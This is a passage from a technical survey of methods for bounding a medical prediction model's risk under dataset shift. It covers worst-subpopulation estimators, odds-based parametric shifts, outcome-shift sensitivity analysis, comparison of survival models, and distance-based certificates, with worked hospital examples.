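The fitted loss is now used only to set the threshold and select the patients above it. If the selected patients make up exactly a fraction a of the fold, the estimate is their average observed loss. If they make up 38% when a is 40%, the formula assigns the missing 2% a loss equal to the threshold.

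### Ties between patients

That filling-in causes problems when S and F are discrete, because many patients then have the same fitted loss. With a share of 10% and the fit in the table above, the worst 100 patients should all come from the 200 who are old and tested, so the threshold is that group's fitted rate of 21.1%. No patient has a fitted loss above this threshold, so the procedure selects nobody and the correction is zero. The estimate is 21.1%, although the true worst-case risk is 30%.

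Subbaswamy and colleagues solve this by adding a little random noise to each patient's loss, as does the AFISP software. The procedure then selects about half of the old, tested patients at random and averages their observed losses, which gives about 30%. In the sepsis analysis, the noise was between 0 and 0.00001, so it could change the worst-case risk by at most 0.00001, because no patient's loss rises by more than that.

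### What the intervals rely on

A central limit theorem justifies the interval. As the dataset grows, the estimate's distribution approaches a normal distribution centred on the true worst-case risk, with the same spread as if the analyst had known μ exactly. In large samples, the 95% interval therefore contains the true value about 95% of the time.

This holds only if the fitted μ improves quickly enough. Subbaswamy and colleagues and Li and colleagues both assume that the largest error in μ for any kind of patient shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 times as many cases, that error must shrink by a factor of more than 10, while the final estimate's margin of error shrinks by a factor of about 32. The fit can therefore improve more slowly than the final estimate.

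A weaker condition is enough for a closely related estimator. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) estimates the average effect of a policy on the people it affects worst, and requires the error in the estimated function to shrink only at a rate of n^(−1/4), or by a factor of 5.6 with 1,000 times the data. Even this rate can be hard to achieve with many variables. It can be guaranteed if the true function has more derivatives than half the number of variables (more than ten for 20 continuous variables), or if it is linear and depends on only a few of them.

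An analyst can't confirm from the data that such conditions hold. Subbaswamy and colleagues distinguish two ways they can fail. If the fitted μ never converges to the true μ, the estimate converges to a wrong value. If the fitted μ converges too slowly, the estimate may still converge to the right value, but the interval may be wrong.

### Smaller shares need more data

The table shows the margins of error for the hospital when age and testing may shift. These margins are calculated as if μ were known, so margins in practice could be less reliable.

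| Share a | Worst-case risk | Patients selected, of 1,000 | 95% margin (points) | Patients needed for a 2-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 12.2% | 1,000 | 2.0 | about 1,000 |
| 40% | 21.5% | 400 | 4.1 | about 4,100 |
| 10% | 30.0% | 100 | 9.0 | about 20,000 |
| 5% | 30.0% | 50 | 12.7 | about 39,000 |

When the loss has a maximum, as it does here, the variance grows more slowly than the 1/a² scaling that Subbaswamy and colleagues warn about, which would quadruple the variance whenever the share a is halved. The formula contains 1/a², but only the selected patients contribute to the varying part of the score, and there are fewer of them when a is small. Between the last two rows of the table, the variance doubles.

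However, the need for larger samples is unavoidable. For treatment effects, Jeong and Namkoong prove that their estimator has the lowest variance attainable in large samples under standard conditions. They recommend using this minimum variance to calculate how many people a study needs before it begins.

Noise can also make separate estimates of worst-case risk fall as the share gets smaller, which the true risk never does. Kallus fixes this by sorting the estimates into the right order, which can only improve them.

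### Guarantees for a fixed sample size

A central limit theorem describes what happens as the dataset grows, and an analyst may want a guarantee for the dataset at hand. Li and colleagues prove several. One of them bounds the error of the estimate from a single fold by

(2/a) × (E + A + C × B × (2K log(2/δ)/n)^(1/4)).

E measures how much worse the fitted μ predicts losses in that fold than the best model of its type would, and A is the average gap between that best model and the true μ. B is the largest possible loss, K is the number of folds, and C is an unspecified constant. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ.

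This bound is called dimension-free because the number of variables affects it only through how well the fitted model predicts. The paper's other bounds depend on the complexity of the whole class of models considered, which is very large for deep networks, but a deep network that predicts well on new cases can still have a small E.

The bound is more useful for understanding the sources of error than for computing an interval, because A depends on the unknown true μ and the last term is large. If C were 1, then with 1,000 patients, two folds, a share of 40% and 95% confidence, the last term alone would allow an error of 186 percentage points. With a million patients, it would still allow 33 points. In practice, an analyst has to rely on the interval from the central limit theorem.

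Li and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they could calculate the true worst-case loss. They generated cases with five independent, normally distributed variables and reversed the rule for the correct label in the 5% of cases with the highest values of the first variable, a group on which a typical classifier does badly. With only the first variable allowed to shift and a = 30%, the true worst-case loss was 0.647. They estimated it from samples of 1,000 to 256,000 cases, doubling the size each time and repeating each experiment 40 times. The estimates approached the true value as the samples grew.

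This is an easy test, since μ depended on only one variable. It is also unclear whether the simulation tested the correction, because its estimate has the same notation as the plug-in version. The results are averages and error bars across the repetitions, which do not show how often a 95% interval would have contained 0.647.

### A dispute over the 2021 estimator

In December 2025, Li and colleagues argued that the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues is not debiased and that its proof is wrong. They object to how it handles the threshold. Li and colleagues find the threshold that minimises the dual formula on the held-out fold, so it is part of the quantity they estimate. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate it on the other folds and plug it in, which adds a second fitted component whose errors also need correcting. Li and colleagues add that the 2021 paper cites Jeong and Namkoong for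 this approach, although Jeong and Namkoong did not treat the threshold that way.

A short calculation suggests that the estimator is debiased after all. Take the case with no fixed variables. Let η be the true threshold and h the correct selection, and let b be the share of the population that the procedure actually selects. Averaging the simplified score over the population and subtracting the true worst-case risk gives

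error = (η̂ − η) × (1 − b/a) + (1/a) × E_P[(ĥ − h) × (μ − η)].

The first term is the error in the threshold times the relative error in the size of the selected group, so when both are small, the term is much smaller. When μ is known exactly, this happens because the true threshold minimises the dual formula, which is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the threshold barely changes the result.

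The second term comes from patients whom the procedure wrongly includes or leaves out. If the fitted μ and the threshold are nearly right, these patients' true μ must be close to the threshold. The term is therefore a small share of patients multiplied by a small distance from the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is off by 2 points and the procedure selects 42% of patients instead of 40%. The first term is then 0.1 points. If the procedure misplaces 4% of patients and their μ is on average 1 point from the threshold, the second term is also 0.1 points in size. Halving all these errors would cut each term to a quarter. By contrast, if the fitted losses in a plug-in estimate are 2 points too low among the selected patients, the estimate is also 2 points too low, and halving that error only halves the bias.

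The two debiased estimators are also very similar. If they use the same fitted μ and select the same patients, their corrections are identical, and they differ only in where they compute the threshold for the dual formula. Li and colleagues take the minimum on the fold set aside, so their estimate is never higher than the other. The gap should be tiny in a large sample, because both thresholds come from random parts of the same dataset and the formula is flat near its minimum.

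Kallus's work independently supports this conclusion. He also estimates the threshold separately and plugs it in, and his score has the same form as the simplified one above, with the signs reversed because low effects are bad in his setting. He proves a central limit theorem for it.

The criticism of the proof is stronger. Subbaswamy and colleagues justify one step with Danskin's theorem, which describes how the result of an optimisation changes when its inputs change. But their score contains no optimisation, because they have already plugged in the threshold. They also acknowledge that the score is not smooth enough for the general theorem on debiased estimators they want to use, and they fill that gap with an argument adapted from Jeong and Namkoong.

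The case with fixed variables remains unsettled. The results borrowed from Jeong and Namkoong are for a single threshold, but fixed variables require one for every value of F. The theorems of Kallus and of Li and colleagues do not cover fixed variables either. The calculation above can be repeated at each value of F, which suggests that the estimator is still debiased if the fitted thresholds are all accurate, but this is not a full proof. The gap matters in practice because only the 2021 estimator can be used for questions like the one behind the 18.0% figure, where age is fixed and testing may shift.

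*Mathematics of Operations Research* has published the paper by Li and colleagues, and there appears to be no published reply from Subbaswamy and colleagues.

### A poor fit makes the model look safer

Large errors in μ are a bigger practical concern than the small ones under dispute. If the selected group has the right size, the first term in the error formula is zero. The second term is never positive, because every patient wrongly included has a μ below the true threshold and every patient wrongly left out has a μ above it. Apart from sampling noise, a badly fitted μ can therefore only make the estimate too low.

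This is because the corrected estimate is the average loss of an actual group of patients, and no group of that size defined by S and F can have a higher average loss than the worst one. The table shows the hospital example with a = 40% when the fit misses some of the pattern.

| Fitted model of μ | Patients selected | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks all four groups correctly | 320 tested, 80 old and untested | 21.5% |
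| Uses testing but ignores age | 320 tested, 80 untested at random | 20.8% |
| Uses age but ignores testing | All 400 old | 20.0% |
| Predicts the same loss for everyone | 400 at random | 12.2% |

In the last row, the analyst would mistake a fit that found nothing for evidence that the model is perfectly stable. The interval would not reveal this mistake, since it would be centred on 12.2%.

Kallus proves the corresponding result for treatment effects and treats it as an advantage, because he wants to detect harm and a poor fit can only lead him to underestimate it. He therefore used a simple linear model to study a hypothetical switch from privately run to public job counselling in France. The average effect on re-employment was an increase of 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But he found, with 90% confidence, that the switch would reduce re-employment on average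 in a subpopulation of about 56% of jobseekers.

A safety reviewer can reject a model whose estimated worst-case risk is unacceptable without worrying much about the fit of μ. If the estimate looks acceptable, the reviewer needs evidence that the fit is good, because the true worst-case risk could still be higher.

Small shares make this problem worse. Subbaswamy and colleagues caution that methods which smooth their predictions can hide rare groups with high losses, so the estimate may be too low unless the dataset is large. Li and colleagues saw signs of this with classifiers of satellite images, where the fitted losses were lower than the highest observed losses. Some gap is normal because μ is an average and varies less than individual losses, but they concluded that simple fits may consistently underestimate μ.

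The shortfall can also distort comparisons between models. If one model's errors are harder to predict from S, its estimated worst-case loss will be further below its true value, and it may look safer than another model for that reason alone. In the satellite study, the shortfall was greater for the models that already looked worse, so correcting it would probably have widened the gap between them and the others.

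As a precaution, an analyst can fit μ in several ways and compare the corrected estimates. Apart from random error, each estimate is at or below the true value, so the highest is the closest to it. But reporting the highest would overstate the risk if the differences were mostly noise, so it is better to choose the fit on one part of the data and compute the estimate on another.

The analyst should also check the size of the selected group, because the result about the direction of error depends on it. With fixed variables, the selected share must equal a at every value of F. If a is 40% and the procedure selects 50% of young patients and 25% of old ones, the overall share can still be 40%, but the selected group no longer has the hospital's age mix. The estimate could then be too high or too low.

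## The case for bounding changes in odds

The worst subpopulation may not resemble the patients of any hospital that will ever exist, so even an accurate estimate of its loss may not be useful. Thams, Oberst and Sontag make this objection in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*. They argue that an uncertainty set should consist of changes that someone could recognise, such as doctors ordering a test more freely, and that the analyst should state how large a change it allows. They measure that size in odds.

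### An implausible hospital

In their laboratory example, half of the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. A model that predicts disease from whether the doctor ordered the test, and from any result, is right 75% of the time.

If disease status is the fixed variable, testing is the shifting one, and the share is 20%, the worst subpopulation must include 20% of the healthy patients and 20% of the sick ones. Since 27% of the healthy patients were tested, all the healthy patients included can be tested ones. Similarly, all the sick patients included can be untested. The result is a hospital where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, and where the model is right only 16% of the time. The same happens at any share below 27%.

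One reply is to enlarge the share, which makes the shift smaller but doesn't change its direction. At a share of 50%, doctors in the worst case still test 54% of the healthy and 46% of the sick. They test the sick more often only at shares above about 54%. But a share that large would also exclude a hospital that tests 60% of its healthy patients, and such a hospital could easily exist.

Another reply is to change the fixed variables. If F is empty, the rule selects patients by testing alone, so sick patients stay more common among the tested than among the untested. But the proportion of sick patients then rises whenever testing does, even though ordering a test doesn't make people ill. Neither reply lets the analyst say that doctors may test more or less than before but will still test sick patients more often than healthy ones.

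The objection is therefore sound if the worst subpopulation is meant to represent the next hospital, but weaker if the aim is to find the patients the model serves worst. Healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not make up 27% of the original data, and the model fails most of them. Thams and colleagues themselves call the two approaches complementary.

### Shifting the log-odds

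The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Thams and colleagues describe a shift by adding a function s to the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds of S given F = old log-odds of S given F + s(F; δ).

The simplest choice is s = δ, which multiplies everyone's odds by e^δ. The analyst can give young and old patients separate values of δ to let testing change differently in each group. The original odds can depend on F in any way, since only the change has a fixed form.

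Suppose the example hospital doubles the odds of testing at every age, so that δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5 for the young and from 1 to 2 for the old. Doctors then test a third of the young instead of 20%, and two thirds of the old instead of 50%. If the error rates in the four groups stay the same, the risk is

0.6 × (5% + 10% × 1/3) + 0.4 × (10% + 20% × 2/3) = 14.3%,

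up from 12.2%.

We use odds because the same change in probability can be small or large in practice, depending on the starting probability. Adding 10 percentage points to a 60% chance is a modest change, but adding 10 points to a chance of 1 in 10,000 makes the event about a thousand times as common. Doubling the odds raises the 60% chance to 75% and the rare one to about 2 in 10,000. A doctor may still find odds hard to judge, but for a uniform shift, each value of δ corresponds to exactly one overall testing rate, so the analyst can describe a doubling of the odds as a rise in testing from 32% to 47% of patients.

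Doubling the odds of testing makes no group more than 1.67 times as common, so the resulting distribution is among those allowed at a 60% share, where the worst-subpopulation bound was 15.7%. The subpopulation that reaches this bound doubles the odds of testing for young patients but multiplies them by five for old patients. A cap on the density ratio permits much larger changes in odds for common events than for rare ones. At a 40% share, the worst subpopulation contains no untested old patients, which no finite change in odds could produce.

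Thams and colleagues suggest setting the limits in consultation with experts. They illustrate how this might work in the laboratory example, using one parameter for a general change in testing and another for an extra change among the sick.

| Limits on the shift | Worst case | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Doctors test all the healthy and none of the sick | 16% |
| Extra change among the sick limited to a factor of e in the odds | Doctors test nobody | 50% |
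| Same change for everyone, and testing falls by at most 20 points | Doctors test less in both groups | 69% |

Each round removes a worst case that the experts find unrealistic. But this procedure also gives a developer an easy way to improve a bad result, since tightening the limits always makes the model look safer. The experts see the estimated loss next to the shift, so they might reject a shift partly because the loss is embarrassing. It would be better to show them only the testing rates and to settle the limits before computing any losses.

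The approach extends beyond yes-or-no variables to any variable with a finite number of values, and to continuous variables whose distribution belongs to the exponential family, a standard class that includes the normal distribution. Several mechanisms can shift at once, such as the age mix and the testing policy, but all the relevant variables must be recorded.

### Computing the risk after a shift

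For a yes-or-no variable S with original odds o and a uniform shift, the density ratio is

w = e^(δS) × (1 + o)/(1 + e^δ × o).

When the hospital doubles the odds of testing, w is 1.67 for young patients who are tested and 0.83 for those who are not. For old patients, it is 1.33 and 0.67. Reweighting the wrong diagnoses by w, also called importance weighting, gives 30 + 20 + 80 + 13.3 = 143.3 per 1,000, or 14.3% again. Importance weighting requires a fitted model of how testing depends on age, but no model of the loss.

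Importance weighting works well for yes-or-no variables, whose weights usually stay moderate, but it can fail badly for continuous ones. Thams and colleagues consider a normally distributed variable whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations. The variance of the weighted estimate grows roughly like e^(δ²), because a few extreme cases receive most of the weight. When the loss is the variable itself, the variance is about 12.6/n for a shift of one standard deviation and about 300,000/n for a shift of three, where n is the number of cases.

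Their alternative is a second-order approximation, which describes the risk near the original distribution by its slope and curvature:

R(δ) ≈ R(0) + G × δ + ½ × H × δ².

With a uniform shift, the slope G is the average covariance between the loss and S among cases with the same F. In the example, it measures how much more often the model errs on tested patients than on untested patients of the same age. The curvature H is the same average with S replaced by its squared deviation from its expected value. The analyst can estimate both without density ratios by predicting the loss and S from F, then averaging products of the prediction errors. For the normal variable, the variance after a shift of three standard deviations is about 350/n instead of 300,000/n.

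In the hospital example, G is 0.0296 and H is 0.0058. The table compares the approximation with the exact risk.

| Odds of testing multiplied by | Patients tested | Exact risk | Approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 47% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 62% | 16.4% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 76% | 18.1% | 19.6% |
| 32 | 92% | 20.1% | 25.9% |

The approximation is good for small shifts and useless for very large ones. The last figure exceeds 21%, the risk if doctors tested everybody. Thams and colleagues prove that the error is at most δ²/2 times the largest change in curvature between no shift and the full shift. The analyst cannot compute this bound from G and H alone, because it depends on the curvature in the shifted distributions.

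The approximation also makes it easier to search for the worst shift. With several parameters, δ becomes a list of numbers, G a list of slopes and H a table of curvatures. The analyst looks for the δ that maximises the approximate risk while keeping the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared components) within a limit λ. The approximate risk can have several peaks, which generally makes the highest one hard to find. But fast algorithms can find it when the function is quadratic and has a single quadratic limit, as in this case, which is known as the trust region problem. The limit can also be stricter for some variables than for others.

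If the odds of testing can change separately for young and old patients, and λ is 0.98 (the length of a shift that doubles both), the worst shift multiplies the odds by about 2.3 for the old and 1.7 for the young. Its exact risk still rounds to 14.3%, so doubling the odds for everyone was already close to the worst change of that size.

### A test on artificial faces

To test the search, Thams and colleagues needed to know a model's true accuracy after a shift, so they created the data themselves. They trained an image generator on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick. They sampled combinations of attributes from known probabilities and used the generator to produce a matching face for each. They then fine-tuned a neural network on 12,000 of these images to classify gender. They chose this task for illustration and do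 not endorse it.

Eight attributes could shift, and their probabilities could depend on gender, age and other attributes, which gave 31 parameters. With λ = 2, a shift could multiply one of the odds by up to 7.4 or spread smaller changes over many of them. Each of 100 runs used 1,000 labelled images to search for the worst shift, once with the approximation and once by maximising the importance-weighted estimate directly. New images were then drawn from each shifted distribution to measure the true accuracy.

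The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2%. It fell to an average of 87.4% under the shifts found by the approximation and 88.9% under those found by direct reweighting. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of runs and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 for direct reweighting. In a typical run, the worst shift made baldness more common among older women and less common among men, which suggests that the classifier was relying on hair to recognise gender. None of 400 random shifts of the same size hurt accuracy as much.

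They repeated the experiment with larger limits. All figures in the table are average accuracies.

| Limit λ | Found by approximation: true | Estimated by approximation | Estimated by reweighting | Found by reweighting: true | Estimated by reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

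A search that maximises a noisy estimate tends to pick shifts that look bad by chance. At λ = 10, direct reweighting predicted an accuracy of 13%, but the true figure was almost 60%. The best combination used the approximation to find the shift and reweighting to estimate its effect, and was within about two points of the truth at every limit.

Even this combination doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the risk. At λ = 10, it gave an accuracy of 62.5%, but direct reweighting had found shifts with a true accuracy of 59.6%. For large limits, the estimate is evidence of one serious weakness, and there may be worse ones. The experiment also tested only the search and the estimate, not the method's assumption that the images for a given set of attributes stay the same. That assumption was bound to hold because the same generator produced every face. Real photographs from another country might differ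 in ways that no attribute label captures.

### When the outcome changes too

The analyst can also bound how much the odds of disease change between settings for patients with the same record. This covers concept shift, which a limit on testing odds does not. The model gives all these patients the same diagnosis, so the bound also limits how much their odds of a wrong diagnosis change.

Small changes of this kind can raise the risk substantially. In the hospital example, suppose we treat each of the four groups as a single kind of record, and the odds of an error rise by 22% in all of them. The error rate for old, tested patients then rises from 30% to 34.4%, and the overall risk rises to 14.3%, the same as when the hospital doubles the odds of testing.

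This calculation keeps the evaluation hospital's mix of patients. The existing methods take the mix from unlabelled records in the new setting, so they need more than the evaluation dataset. A hospital often has these records long before it knows the outcomes, especially if the model predicts survival over several years.

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, assume that the outcome distribution changes by an exponential tilt. For a yes-or-no outcome, this multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, e^t. The analyst estimates each new patient's chance of the outcome from the labelled data, multiplies the odds by e^t, and computes the expected loss. Averaging these losses over the new patients gives one risk estimate for each value of t. A correction based on the observed losses makes the risk estimate less sensitive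 to small errors in the estimated chances, but it can still be wrong if the model for those chances is wrong.

t cannot be estimated without outcomes from the new setting, so Steingrimsson and colleagues choose its range from how common the outcome might be there. Their example uses a study of heart surgery in which some patients joined a randomised trial and others declined. They built and tested a model of death within ten years on the patients who declined, then estimated the model's risk for trial participants. Of the patients who declined, 18.6% died. Allowing the death rate among trial participants to be between half and twice that gave values of t from −0.95 to 1.25, which multiply the odds of death by 0.39 to 3.5.

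They measured performance by the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.27, mostly because the death rate varied. A forecast of 18.6% for every patient would score about 0.09 at the lowest death rate and 0.27 at the highest. The range is therefore little help in judging whether this model is a good choice. For that, the analyst would have to compare it with an alternative under the same death rates.

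The tilt also moves every patient's odds in the same direction, which can hide a serious problem. Suppose the example model diagnoses the old, tested patients as sick and everyone else as healthy. If the odds of disease rise by 22% for everyone, the model makes fewer errors on the old, tested patients and more on the others, and the overall risk is 12.6%. If the odds fall by the same factor, it is 12.0%. The risk reaches 14.3% only if disease becomes less likely in the old, tested group and more likely in the others, which a single tilt cannot produce.

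### Comparing two models before the outcomes arrive

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, let the change vary between patients and limit only its size. They consider a hospital deciding whether to replace its survival model with another. The hospital knows what both models predict for its patients but not yet who will survive. For patients with the same pair of predictions, the log-odds of survival may differ from those in the original data by up to γ in either direction.

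With γ = 0.2, the odds of survival are between e^(−0.2) = 0.82 and e^0.2 = 1.22 times the original odds. A 50% chance of survival could become 45% to 55%, and a 90% chance could become 88% to 92%. The limit has to hold whether patients with the same predictions have different survival chances than before or the same pair of predictions comes from a different mix of patients.

The hospital wants to know which model has the lower Brier risk. Bounding each model's risk separately and subtracting one interval from the other would combine results that cannot occur together. For patients whose original chance of survival was 75%, the new chance is between 71% and 79% when γ = 0.2. The existing model predicts 75% for these patients, and the candidate predicts 90%.

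| | Survival 71% | Survival 79% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate's Brier risk | 0.241 | 0.182 |
| Existing model's Brier risk | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| Difference | 0.034 | 0.012 |

The existing model is better at both ends, and therefore everywhere in between, because the difference changes linearly with the chance of survival. Subtracting the separate intervals gives a range from −0.026 to 0.072, which doesn't show which model is better. The lower end of that range compares the candidate's risk when 79% survive with the existing model's risk when 71% survive, but both models are applied to the same patients, so the survival rate must be the same for both.

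Choi and colleagues bound the difference directly. If q₀ is the existing model's prediction, q₁ the candidate's and m the new chance of survival, the difference in Brier risk is the average of

q₁² − q₀² − 2 × (q₁ − q₀) × m.

The worst case for the candidate occurs when m is as low as γ allows wherever the candidate predicts higher survival than the other model, and as high as γ allows wherever it predicts lower survival. The opposite choices give the best case. These bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is possible under the assumptions. They are never wider than the bounds from subtraction, and they are narrower whenever the two models' predictions for some patients fall on the same side of 50%. If the two models are identical, the direct bounds are both zero, while subtraction still produces a range.

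The hospital also has to allow for sampling error. Choi and colleagues repeatedly resample both datasets and use the variation to widen the bounds into a 95% envelope. The procedure favours the candidate if the whole envelope is below zero and the existing model if the whole envelope is above zero. Otherwise it defers because the evidence is insufficient, though one model may still be better than the other.

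Besides three retrospective applications to cancer cohorts, they ran simulations in which the existing model was truly better under every shift with γ up to 0.5. They varied the number of labelled patients from 100 to 500 and the censoring rate from 30% to 70%. A censored patient leaves the study before the event, so the outcome may remain unknown. Each of the 15 combinations had 500 new patients and 1,000 repetitions. The table shows some of the results for γ = 0.2. Coverage is the fraction of repetitions in which the envelope contained the true bounds at every tested γ. It should be at least 0.95.

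| Censoring | Labelled patients | Correct choice, direct | Correct choice, subtraction | Coverage, direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 100 | 25.2% | 7.2% | 0.91 |
| 30% | 500 | 83.5% | 9.5% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 100 | 24.8% | 10.5% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 500 | 60.4% | 10.1% | 0.92 |
| 70% | 100 | 27.0% | 19.6% | 0.81 |
| 70% | 500 | 41.0% | 17.9% | 0.86 |

Direct bounding is clearly more informative than subtraction under the same assumptions. Subtraction produced ranges about 2.5 times as wide, and at γ = 0.3 its range included zero even with unlimited data. Direct bounding favoured the wrong model in at most 1 of 1,000 repetitions in any combination.

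Coverage is a more serious concern. It was only 0.79 to 0.86 across both methods under 70% censoring, and direct bounding fell short of 0.95 in every combination. With 100 labelled patients, direct bounding reached a verdict slightly more often under 70% censoring than under 30%, even though heavier censoring leaves less information. This suggests that the envelopes were too narrow and that some of the correct verdicts were luck. The low error rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the existing model was better under every allowed shift. The simulations used models of the correct form for both survival and censoring, which a hospital cannot count on having, and they did not test what happens if the real shift exceeds γ.

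### Choosing the limit

Hospitals cannot work out γ from the unlabelled records. Choi and colleagues advise them to base it on clinical knowledge or outside evidence and to report the value of γ at which the verdict changes. A doctor who thinks the odds of survival could differ by a factor of up to 1.25 would set γ at 0.22.

The same numerical limit can allow different amounts of change in different methods. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a treatment that worked in a trial will work elsewhere. It requires each outcome in the new setting to be between 1/Λ and Λ times as likely as it was among similar trial patients. With Λ = 1.22, a 50% chance of recovery could fall to 41% or rise to 59%, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.44. Limiting the change in odds itself to a factor of 1.22 allows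 only 45% to 55%.

Asiaee and colleagues avoid committing to one limit by reporting the smallest Λ at which the treatment might have no benefit.

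## The case for measuring the distance to failure

All the methods so far require the analyst to choose a limit, such as a subpopulation share, a factor for the odds or a γ. A reviewer can avoid this choice, much as Asiaee and colleagues did, by stating the highest acceptable risk and then finding the smallest shift that raises the model's risk to that level, called the model's breaking point. Finding it requires a measure of how far any distribution Q is from the evaluation distribution P.

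### Distances based on the density ratio

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance, another name for relative entropy, is the average logarithm of the density ratio w among cases in the new setting:

KL(Q, P) = E_Q[log w].

The KL distance is zero if the two distributions are the same. For the hospital that tests more, it is 0.14, which is the average of the logarithms of the four density ratios (0.75, 2, 0.4 and 1.6) over that hospital's own patients. The hospital with older patients is closer, at 0.08.

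A cruder measure, such as the difference in average age, would miss some harmful shifts. If a model does badly on both the very young and the very old, its risk could be much higher at a hospital with more of both, even if the average age is the same. Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, makes this argument about policies whose effects vary with income.

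Suppose the uncertainty set contains every distribution within a KL distance ρ of P, and only the mix of S may shift. The worst-case risk is then

the minimum over λ > 0 of (ρ + log E_P[e^(λμ)])/λ.

To see why, tilt P so that each kind of case becomes more common in proportion to e^(λμ). The KL distance from Q to this tilted distribution works out as

KL(Q, P) − λ × R(Q) + log E_P[e^(λμ)].

A KL distance is never negative, so for any λ, R(Q) can't exceed the expression in the formula. With the best λ, the tilted distribution reaches the bound.

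In the running example, with ρ = 0.1 and both age and testing allowed to shift, the best λ is about 4.2 and the worst-case risk is 16.7%. The share of the hospital's patients who are old and tested rises from 20% to 39%, and the share who are young and untested falls from 48% to 32%. Unlike the worst subpopulation, which often excludes a group, tilting never removes one entirely.

The Hellinger distance H compares the square roots of the two distributions. For a finite number of groups,

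H² = 1 − the sum over groups of √(P × Q).

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no cases in common. The older hospital is at 0.14 and the hospital that tests more is at 0.19.

### A certificate for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used the Hellinger distance to bound a model's risk without any knowledge of how the model works. Their certificate needs the average loss m, its variance v, the largest possible loss B and a radius ρ. With c = 1 − ρ² and s² = 1 − c², the bound is

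m + 2cs√v + s² × (B − m − v/(B − m)).

The bound holds as long as the radius isn't too large. The limit is about 0.81 in the hospital example, where the bound reaches 100%. For a finite dataset, Weber and colleagues add margins for the error in the estimated mean and variance.

The table compares this bound with KL bounds for the two other hospitals. Each bound uses that hospital's actual distance as the radius, which an analyst would not normally know.

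| | Older hospital | Hospital that tests more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual risk | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| KL bound, age and testing may shift | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| KL bound, anything may shift | 27.1% | 32.4% |
| Hellinger certificate | 28.1% | 34.0% |

The choice of what is allowed to shift matters much more here than the choice of how to measure the shift. The Hellinger certificate is loose because it lets the true diagnoses shift along with the patients' records. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this. Even if an analyst is worried only about covariate shift, the certificate also covers every other kind of shift of the same size.

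When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the formula itself adds no slack, because some distribution at that distance has exactly that error rate. It is the distribution that makes every wrongly diagnosed patient more common by the same factor. But the certificate then can't distinguish two models with the same average error rate. The worst-subpopulation risk has the same limitation when anything may shift.

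The main achievement of Weber and colleagues was to obtain informative bounds for a large image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object, when rival certificates worked only for small or very smooth models. They also generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for two smaller datasets. The actual errors always fell within the certified range, usually well inside it, partly because random shifts are rarely close to the worst possible shift.

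The certificate was much tighter in a test with coloured digits. In the original images, colour perfectly predicted the answer, and the classifier learned to rely on it. Weber and colleagues then mixed in images with the colours swapped. For a classifier that gets every original image right and every swapped image wrong, the formula gives exactly the share of swapped images, which is the classifier's actual error rate. The test's design therefore made it close to the worst case, and real shifts would rarely be so unfavourable.

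*C-RAG* (2024) later applied the same certificate to language models that retrieve documents before answering. Someone still has to supply the radius, and Weber and colleagues concede that estimating a Hellinger distance from real data is largely an open problem, even with unlabelled cases from the new setting.

### Distances that move cases

The swapped digits were outside the support of the original data. Hellinger distance stays below 1 while some of the old cases remain, but KL distance becomes infinite if any new kind of case appears. Suppose a hospital buys a new blood analyser that adds 0.05 to every reading, and none of the new readings occurred before. The KL distance is then infinite and the Hellinger distance is 1, even though the patients are almost the same.

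This is a small shift under optimal-transport distance, which is the lowest average cost of turning P into Q by moving probability from one kind of case to another. The cost of moving from z to z′ is c(z, z′). If c is an ordinary distance, the result is the Wasserstein distance, and the new analyser produces a shift of 0.05.

Blanchet and Murthy proved that the worst-case risk within a transport distance δ is

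the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λδ + E_P[the maximum over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − λ × c(z, z′))].

Here, λ sets the penalty for moving away from a recorded patient. For each patient on record, the formula substitutes a nearby record with a higher loss only if the increase in loss exceeds the penalty for the move. The proof requires only mild continuity conditions on the cost and loss functions.

Raising the example hospital's error rate from 12.2% to 20% would require changing the records of 78 patients in every 1,000. The smallest total change comes from choosing the correctly diagnosed patients whose records are closest to ones that the model would diagnose differently. If their readings had to move by 0.2 on average, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.078 × 0.2 = 0.0156.

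This calculation assumes that a patient's true diagnosis stays the same when the record changes. That is reasonable for a small measurement error, but not for a large change in blood pressure, which could come with a different disease. Reweighting doesn't need this assumption, because every case it uses has an observed outcome.

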